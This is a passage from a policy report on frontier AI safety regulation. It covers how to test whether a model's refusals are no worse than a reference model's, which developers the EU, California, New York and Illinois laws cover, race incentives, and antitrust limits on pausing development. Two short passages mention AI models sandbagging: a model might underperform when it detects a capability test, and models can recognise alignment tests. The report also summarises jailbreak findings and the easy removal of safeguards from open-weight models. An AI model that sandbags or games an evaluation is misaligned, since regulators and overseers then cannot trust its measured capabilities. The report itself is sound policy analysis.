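| 4,000 | 1.8 points | Passes |

After 100 trials, the developer could truthfully say that it had found no statistically significant difference, but the data would also be compatible with a model that fails more than twice as often as the reference. A reader should therefore look for the upper limit and disregard a bare statement that the models didn't differ significantly.

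With 4,000 trials, the model passes even though the same results show it is worse. The lower limit of the difference is about 0.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain its higher failure rate. "No worse" here means "at most 2 points worse", and the developer should word the claim that way.

The margin matters as much as the number of trials. If the reference model fails on 4% of harmful requests, a margin of 2 percentage points allows a new model to fail on 6%, or 20,000 more per million. That might be tolerable for rude answers but not for instructions for making a pathogen. If the reference model failed only 0.1% of the time, the same margin would allow a failure rate 21 times as high. A regulator should set the margin according to the harm, since a developer could choose one that its own model would pass. The regulator should also keep the same reference model over time. If each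 new model could be 2 points worse than the last, three releases could raise the failure rate from 4% to 10%.

A poor test makes a no-worse claim easier to support. Suppose the true failure rates are 6.5% and 4%, a gap of 2.5 points that exceeds the margin, but the judge misses half of the failures on both models. The observed rates would be 3.25% and 2%. With 4,000 trials each, the upper limit on the difference would be about 1.8 points, so the riskier model would pass. A developer claiming to be no worse therefore benefits from leaving the judge as it is, while one trying to prove that its model is safer has a reason to fix the judge, because missed failures hide its advantage. To guard against this, the tester should first run the test on a model known to be worse by more than the margin, and reject the test if that model passes.

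## Deciding which developers a safety law covers

A developer that claims to be no riskier than a rival usually decides for itself how much evidence to publish. A law can require the evidence, but only from the developers it covers. Lawmakers can define that group by the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, the model's measured capabilities or an official's decision, or they can regulate the company as a whole.

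California's Senate Bill 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. None of the five approaches does well on all three criteria.

### Five tests for coverage

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, but outsiders can't easily check it because companies disclose little about their computing power.

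A compute threshold covers the largest training runs, which have usually produced the most capable models, but it misses models that become dangerous with less training. A developer can avoid it by stopping just below the threshold, or by training a small model on a large model's answers. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computing used to generate training data. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mention only the original training run and later modifications, so a developer there could argue that the computing used to generate the large model's answers doesn't count.

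Revenue is easier to verify and shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before it builds superintelligence, could train an enormous model and stay below any revenue threshold. A company could also let an independent partner sell its model and collect most of the income. The three state laws make this harder by adding the revenue of affiliates, so an AI developer owned by a retailer has to count the retailer's sales. The laws also use the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumped from $400 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

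A law could target the danger directly by using capability tests, for example by covering any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, however little it cost to train. But nobody knows before training whether a model will have that capability, and the test result depends on how hard the testers tried. A company could escape the law by testing its models poorly, and a model that detects the test might deliberately underperform. Regulators can't test every model, so they would need a simpler measure, such as compute, to choose which ones to examine.

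Officials can also designate models individually. In the EU, they may designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities justify it, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Designation can cover an efficient model that a fixed threshold would miss, but only after officials notice it. A developer can delay the decision by disclosing little or disputing the evidence, and a company planning a new model can't be sure whether officials will designate it.

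The fifth approach is to regulate the company. A Carnegie Endowment paper (June 2025) argues that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that American regulators already supervise whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast. Company-based rules can cover everything a developer does, including work on models it never releases, but they miss small companies with unusually efficient models.

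California's Senate Bill 27, introduced on December 8, 2026, takes this approach. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. A company near the $1 billion limit could try to reclassify some research as product support. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass.

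### What current laws cover

The EU has two tiers of rules, both based on training compute. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations have transparency and copyright duties. If a model used more than 10²⁵, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce major risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET lists GPT-4, first released in 2023, among the models above the higher threshold.

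The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's guidance, updated in July 2026, still gives that threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

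California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

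New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

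The table shows which developers have each duty under Senate Bill 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "All" means every frontier developer, "large" means only large ones, and "none" means the Act contains no such duty.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
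| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All | All | All |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | All | All |
| Report critical safety incidents | All, within 15 days | All, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All | None | All |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | Large | Large, from 2028 |
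| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large | Large | Large |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large | Large | Large |
| Let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company | Large | None | Large |
| Register with the state and share the cost of running the law | None | Large | Large, from 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | None | Large, from 2028 |

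New York and Illinois, like California, limit their civil penalties to large developers. Their maximum for a first violation is the same as California's, but it rises to $3 million for each later violation. In California, though, an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three developers offer their models in the EU and in all three states.

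| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | Full safety duties | All duties, including those for large developers |
| B | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Full safety duties | Exempt |
| C (open weights) | 3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Full safety duties | Basic duties, with no civil penalties |

B has safety duties in Paris but none under the state frontier laws in San Francisco, New York City or Chicago. Its $2 billion in revenue doesn't change this, because those laws apply the revenue test only to companies that have passed the compute test. C has duties under those laws, although it earns a twentieth as much as B. The EU puts all three in the same tier, although A earns 400 times as much as C. B could ask the Commission to accept that its model lacks the capabilities the AI Act presumes, but it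 would have to supply the evidence.

B could lose its exemption without training a new model. The state laws add later training to the original total, so if B used another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the same model, its total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶. B would then go straight from exempt to large, because its revenue is already above $500 million. C would become large only if its revenue passed that amount.

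Senate Bill 27 would sort them differently again. All three have passed 10²⁵ operations, so coverage would depend on how much they spend on research. The bill would cover C, despite its small revenue, if investors gave C enough money to spend $1.5 billion a year. It would not cover B if B spent only $800 million.

### Open weights and modified models

Releasing its weights doesn't exempt C from any of these laws. The state laws define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. The AI Act excuses openly released models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, which the 10²⁵ threshold is meant to identify. Some duties are harder for C to carry out, though. It has to report critical incidents it discovers, but it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

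A company that modifies C's model may have no duties. Suppose a start-up downloads the model and uses 10²³ operations to remove its safeguards. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used", so the start-up probably falls outside both laws, even though the modified model is above the threshold. Illinois omits those words, so its attorney general has a slightly stronger argument that C's original training counts too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for C's model is 10²⁶ operations.

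Two companies could use the same wording to split a training run. If one used 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the other added 4 × 10²⁵, the finished model would pass 10²⁶, but neither company would have used that much itself. The state laws combine affiliates' revenue but don't expressly combine their computing power. A court might disregard the split if both companies were subsidiaries of one parent, but it would have more difficulty doing so if they were independent.

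CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which never became law, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Suppliers could help a regulator notice a split run because they know who bought the computing time. The current California and New York laws place duties only on model developers.

### Foreign developers and internal models

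New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A Chinese developer that sells access to customers in New York can therefore be covered even if it has no office there. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, so courts may have to decide which developers outside the state it covers. Illinois requires a large developer to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. All three states would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets.

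CSET expects the EU's rules to influence models sold elsewhere, because training at this scale costs too much for a developer to build a separate model for each jurisdiction. A developer can still sell the same model with different filters in different places, or keep it out of the EU.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The other two states have no matching exemption, so a university that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have basic duties in California but not in New York. Few universities could afford to train such a model now, but that may change as computing gets cheaper.

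A developer's status under the state laws depends on training, so it can be covered without releasing anything. But many of the duties begin only when it makes a model available to others. If C kept its model for its own staff, it would have to report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it wouldn't have to publish a report. A would also have to cover internal use in its safety framework and send summaries of the risks to the state. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that a developer places on the market, so they give less protection against a model that only the developer's staff use.

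Internal models matter more now that developers use them to speed up AI research. Senate Bill 27 would require the largest developers to wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate that research. During the wait, they could still sell customers access to the model and use it for safety and security work.

### How falling training costs undermine a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed to match A's current model after *m* months would be:

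2 × 10²⁶ × 0.5^(*m* ÷ 16)

This falls to 10²⁶ after 16 months and to 5 × 10²⁵, the amount B uses today, after 32 months. A company could then build a model as capable as A's current one and be exempt in all three states. The requirement would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ after about 69 months. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, these periods would be half as long.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more models could cross 10²⁶ operations as computing improves and investment continues. A company might then use that much computing on a fairly ordinary model while a rival builds a more dangerous one with less. Critics of Senate Bill 1047 raised both problems, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (July 2025).

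A legislature that wanted its law to keep covering a fixed danger, such as help with a known biological weapon, would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and the law would gradually reach smaller companies. If it wanted to keep covering only the leading developers instead, it would probably have to raise the threshold as their training runs grew.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and recommend ones that apply to models at the frontier of AI development. The legislature also acknowledges in the Act that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. A threshold that follows the frontier will miss those models by design. Designation would be a better way to cover them, since officials could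 act on evidence about one model without extending the law to every company with a similar computing budget.

### What signing the EU Code changes

The threshold determines which developers have safety duties in the EU, whether or not they sign the code of practice. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to companies with models in the higher tier, so a small company's signature doesn't mean its models are especially powerful.

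Because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, it must show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also not on the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has all its duties under the AI Act but has to find another way to show that it meets them. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code, which gives them a clearer standard and less paperwork. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would not treat signatories as breaking the law merely because they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. That period has ended, so Meta's refusal now mainly leaves it less certain about what the Commission will accept.

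### Proposals to change who is covered

California's first review of its definitions is due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so the thresholds will stay the same until the legislature amends them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November (Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls the choice of which companies the law should cover one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its summary recommends using Senate Bill 53 to gather evidence for later policy and says the state will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, but it doesn't propose new compute or revenue thresholds.

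That last recommendation affects which developers the law should cover, because a company that automates its research could become much more capable before it earns much revenue. The study may also have some influence on the state, since one of its writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Another writer has moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

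Congress could override the state thresholds. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had not settled the matter by early December, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed about an override. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state rules to keep differing after the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

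If Congress overrode the state laws without setting duties of its own, C would have frontier safety duties only in the EU, while B's position wouldn't change. California and New York can already let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard for more of its Act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

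## Arguments for and against the same requirements for every frontier developer

Legislators writing a safety law must decide which developers it covers, and then whether all of them should have the same duties. Few people want identical rules for everyone who trains a model. In the five weeks to mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three want outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards, but only for the most powerful models. It is harder to decide whether a company with such a model should have lighter or different duties because it is small, or because it lets anyone download its models.

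### The weakest model within reach

If one model refuses to help an attacker, they can try others, so protection against misuse depends mainly on the least protected of the capable models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the attacker will probably keep trying until they give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model that complies.

Suppose an attacker tries three equally capable models, and the chances of getting past their safeguards are 1%, 1% and 60%. The chance of success on at least one is about 61%. If the two careful developers make their models ten times harder to break, that chance falls only to 60%. If the third developer matches the other two instead, it falls to 3%. A law that exempted the third developer would therefore do very little to reduce this attacker's chance of success.

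FAR.AI's July tests found differences this large between real products. Some of the jailbreaks that worked used components from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says a person could find in about fifteen minutes. It also says every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence. If so, the developers with weaker safeguards could catch up without a scientific breakthrough.

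The argument assumes that the models are equally capable. A poorly protected model that can't help anyone build a weapon adds little danger, so the argument supports equal protection for equally dangerous models, whoever makes them. FAR.AI also measured how hard the models were to break but didn't measure how many attackers switch models after a refusal.

The weakest model may also be one that the law can't control, such as an open-weight model already on people's computers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities by mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Common safeguards on closed models would then mostly delay misuse by a few months. That delay can be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws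 that the models can find.

### Why a careful company can lose ground

Safeguards cost money and can delay a release. A hypothetical game between two companies shows how this can lead both to skip safeguards. The numbers in the game are one company's profits.

| | Rival adds safeguards | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company adds safeguards | 6 | 3 |
| Company skips safeguards | 8 | 4 |

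If one of two competing companies adds safeguards, the other earns 8 by skipping them and 6 by adding them. If one skips them, the other earns 4 by skipping them and 3 by adding them. Each company therefore earns more by skipping safeguards whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 4, although each would earn 6 if both added them.

A regulator can make skipping safety measures less profitable by fining developers that do it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

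- **Below 1:** skipping is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
- **Between 1 and 2:** each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one adds safeguards and the other skips them.
- **Above 2:** adding safeguards is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The expected penalty must therefore exceed 2 for both companies to add safeguards. A fine of 10 is enough only if the regulator catches more than one violator in five. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20.

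Real fines may be far too small to deter violations. If each unit in the table is worth $100 million, the expected penalty has to exceed $200 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would come close only if a court counted about 200 violations and the state was certain to detect them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a federal proposal that also sets the penalty at $1 million per violation. Lawsuits and lost customers may deter companies more than either penalty.

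If the law in this game covers only one of the companies and the expected penalty is above 2, the covered company adds safeguards and earns 3, while its exempt rival skips them and earns 8. The covered company is worse off than it was without the law, when both earned 4. It therefore has good reason to demand that the law cover its rival too, even if its managers care only about profit.

### What research on AI races adds

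Two recent economic models reach different conclusions about whether companies need a common rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, reaching highly advanced AI sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three.

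A laboratory slows down only if an extra month reduces the danger enough to justify the delay. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory requires a monthly reduction in cumulative hazard of at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the result is about 8.3%. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would require only 0.25%. A racing laboratory demands so much more because it ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates and would also lose ground in the contest.

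The results cover the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest to make the model produce the assumed speed of the race. The reasoning is more useful than the numbers. When Gan required every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell to 53.6%. It didn't fall further partly because the laboratories raised their research share from 50% to 75%. Regulators who impose a common safety duty can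 therefore reduce risk but speed up the race, unless they also limit its speed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, argue that companies may restrain themselves. They model two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more advanced company gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves. When it is high, racing is not stable because each company has too much to lose.

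Restraint can last if the two-company game is repeated. Suppose each company adds safeguards every year, but will stop for good if it catches the other skipping them. Skipping earns a company 8 in the first year and 4 a year after that, instead of 6 every year. The company gains nothing by skipping if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If it can hide its behaviour for two years, the threshold rises from 50% to about 71%. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect in their model, where pacing is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see a company's latest capabilities. So even people who trust companies to restrain themselves have a reason to want every developer to disclose what its internal models can do.

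Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that competition leads people to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but increased the risk of a costly setback. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. An opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 1.8, and players who were behind took more risks.

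The researchers looked for those last two patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. A company with lawyers and a board may also behave differently from a volunteer in an experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a related study of AI models playing the same game, points out that the unsafe choice gives a higher payoff in each round whatever the rival does, as in the two-company game above.

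### Voluntary pledges and comparable claims

If companies have reasons to race, a promise without a penalty may not hold. Competition has already led several developers to weaken their promises to pause. Earlier, in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. None did, and Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

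The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and predicts that it won't slow the race, although its audits could still reduce risk.

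Two weeks earlier, civil society groups asked for something stronger in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published. They called for mandatory standards set by the government, not by AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. They want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so requirements could still differ between states. FAR.AI also signed, which is relevant when weighing its argument that its test results support common standards.

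Voluntary commitments have some advantages. A company can adopt one in days and change it when a better method appears, while a legislature may take years. A developer can also pause general releases without a legal duty to do so, as Anthropic did in November, but that decision didn't bind its competitors.

Requiring every frontier developer to report results from the same test would make their safety claims easier to compare. If the test was poor, the requirement could also make a weak comparison look official.

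Governments could get some of these benefits without a new safety law. FAR.AI suggests making a minimum standard a condition of selling AI to the public sector. The standard would apply to sellers of any size, but a company that didn't want government contracts could ignore it.

### Antitrust limits on private agreements

Developers could try to end the race by agreeing to slow down, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons.

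Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and other developers would stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on why the other developers stop.

| Version | Why the others stop | Antitrust risk |
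|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, because the companies haven't agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

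In the 2026 article, Felstead points out that the features companies would need to make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. These features are firm commitments, a way to check on each other and consequences for anyone who broke the agreement.

A safety justification might not help the companies in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI development because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But to test this, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs'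 losses.

Antitrust law may be discouraging milder forms of cooperation too. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on another developer's outputs) and hadn't discussed how to counter it. In late 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which added to the uncertainty. The article also says commercial and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so an exemption might change less than its supporters hope.

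Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption on July 23, 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introducing the bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- sharing information or assistance to deal with specified AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks.

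The specified risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by a hostile state and a serious loss of human control. Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

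The bill would let companies cooperate without requiring them to, so the developer with the weakest safeguards could stay out. The public couldn't obtain the notices through freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might not learn which companies had agreed to delay what. Just Security's article describes abuse as highly unlikely because of the bill's conditions, but its authors drafted an earlier version of the idea and their organisation advised the sponsors.

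In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the large companies' request for one "a ruse". In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published replies from a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and another preferred direct government regulation of AI.

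A common legal duty would avoid the antitrust problem, which is a good argument for legislation to limit development or release but a weaker one for other duties. Each company can already add filters or publish test results on its own, and sharing information about attacks is probably legal in many cases.

### Fixed costs and smaller developers

Identical duties can be much harder for a small company to afford. For example, if an audit and the staff to support it cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The smaller company may have to take the money from research. The Washington Examiner reports that the audit and data-sharing rules in the federal proposal drew some pushback from the industry.

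A revenue threshold protects the smallest companies but creates a jump in costs just above the line. A company earning $490 million would pay nothing, while one earning $510 million would pay the full $10 million. Regulators could reduce this jump by phasing in the duties, charging fees in proportion to revenue or paying for the audits of smaller developers. Each option would let them require the same level of safety while sharing the costs differently.

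Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden. California's proposed Senate Bill 27 would cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so a $10 million compliance cost would be less than 1% of that spending. Companies covered by existing laws could help show how large the burden is by publishing what they spend on compliance. Those figures would be better evidence than estimates that critics or supporters make before a law takes effect.

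If the cost of meeting the requirements drives companies out of the market, customers will have fewer choices and may pay more. In Gan's model, however, the race is slower with fewer competitors, and the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Someone who accepted the model could still oppose a rule that eliminated small developers, because the model leaves out customers' losses and the political power that the remaining companies would gain.

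### Who writes the rules

Large companies may support a common rule because they already meet it and their rivals don't. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

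Companies can also use their influence to get weaker rules. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI had backed the FRONTIER Act a month earlier, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The large developers therefore don't all want the same law, and they also disagree about who should enforce it. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

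A rule can be good even if it benefits a large company. FAR.AI's minimum standard requires defences that some developers already use, so those companies would find it easier to meet. If the defences work, exempting those companies' rivals would protect competition but leave people at greater risk of harm from attackers. The better test of a proposed duty is whether independent evidence shows that it reduces harm, and whether a cheaper duty would reduce it as much. Critics should have access to that evidence before the rule takes effect.

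Experience in other industries suggests that a common rule isn't enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments have repeatedly proved limited in finance and aviation. Outside testers need agreed measurements, a way to report failures and rules that force a company to fix them. If large developers can influence all three, an apparently strict system may do little to change their behaviour.

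### Open-weight and hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can block dangerous answers and suspend accounts, but an open-weight developer can't do either on other people's computers, where users can also cheaply undo the model's refusal training, as Just Security points out. If a law required every developer to filter its model's answers, an open-weight developer could comply on its own website but couldn't make everyone who downloads the model do the same.

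This gives open-weight developers a reasonable objection to identical technical requirements. Mistral has made the related complaint that the AI Safety Index penalises open models. In July 2026, Cohere and many of the biggest AI companies, but not Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because people who run their own models need chips.

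A fairer rule would require every developer to show that its model, as released, poses an acceptably low risk. The developer of a hosted model could rely partly on filters. An open-weight developer might test what people could do after removing the safeguards, keep dangerous material out of the training data or withhold its most dangerous models. The level of protection would be the same, but the evidence and methods would differ.

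Open-weight developers could object that such a rule would in practice ban some of their releases. For a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, that may be the right result, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. For a less dangerous model, the benefits of private use, outside research and competition may outweigh the risk. A single rule for all open-weight models would treat these cases alike.

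Gan's model includes an argument for openness. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and also help foreign competitors. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it can't show whether open release makes deliberate misuse more likely.

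### When everyone relies on the same method

A legal standard can keep a poor method in use after researchers have found a better one. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts raised this concern about an antitrust exemption, warning that new technology could make rules passed by Congress obsolete. It applies at least as much to safety tests. If a law had required a particular alignment test several years ago, developers might still have to run it even though newer models could easily recognise it.

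A shared method can also make every developer fail at the same time. Suppose five developers use different filters, each of which stops 90% of new attack techniques, and the filters fail independently. A new technique has a 41% chance of beating at least one filter, but only a 0.001% chance of beating all five. If all five developers use the same filter, both chances are 10%.

Whether the shared filter is safer depends on the threat. Someone looking for help with a weapon needs only one model to comply, so the shared filter, with a 10% chance of failure, is safer than five separate filters, with a 41% chance that at least one fails. The separate filters are much safer against someone who wants to disrupt hospitals and banks that use different companies' agents, because that attacker would benefit if one technique worked on all of them. Legislators could require the same result and let developers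 choose their methods, but they would need a reliable way to measure the result.

### Developers abroad

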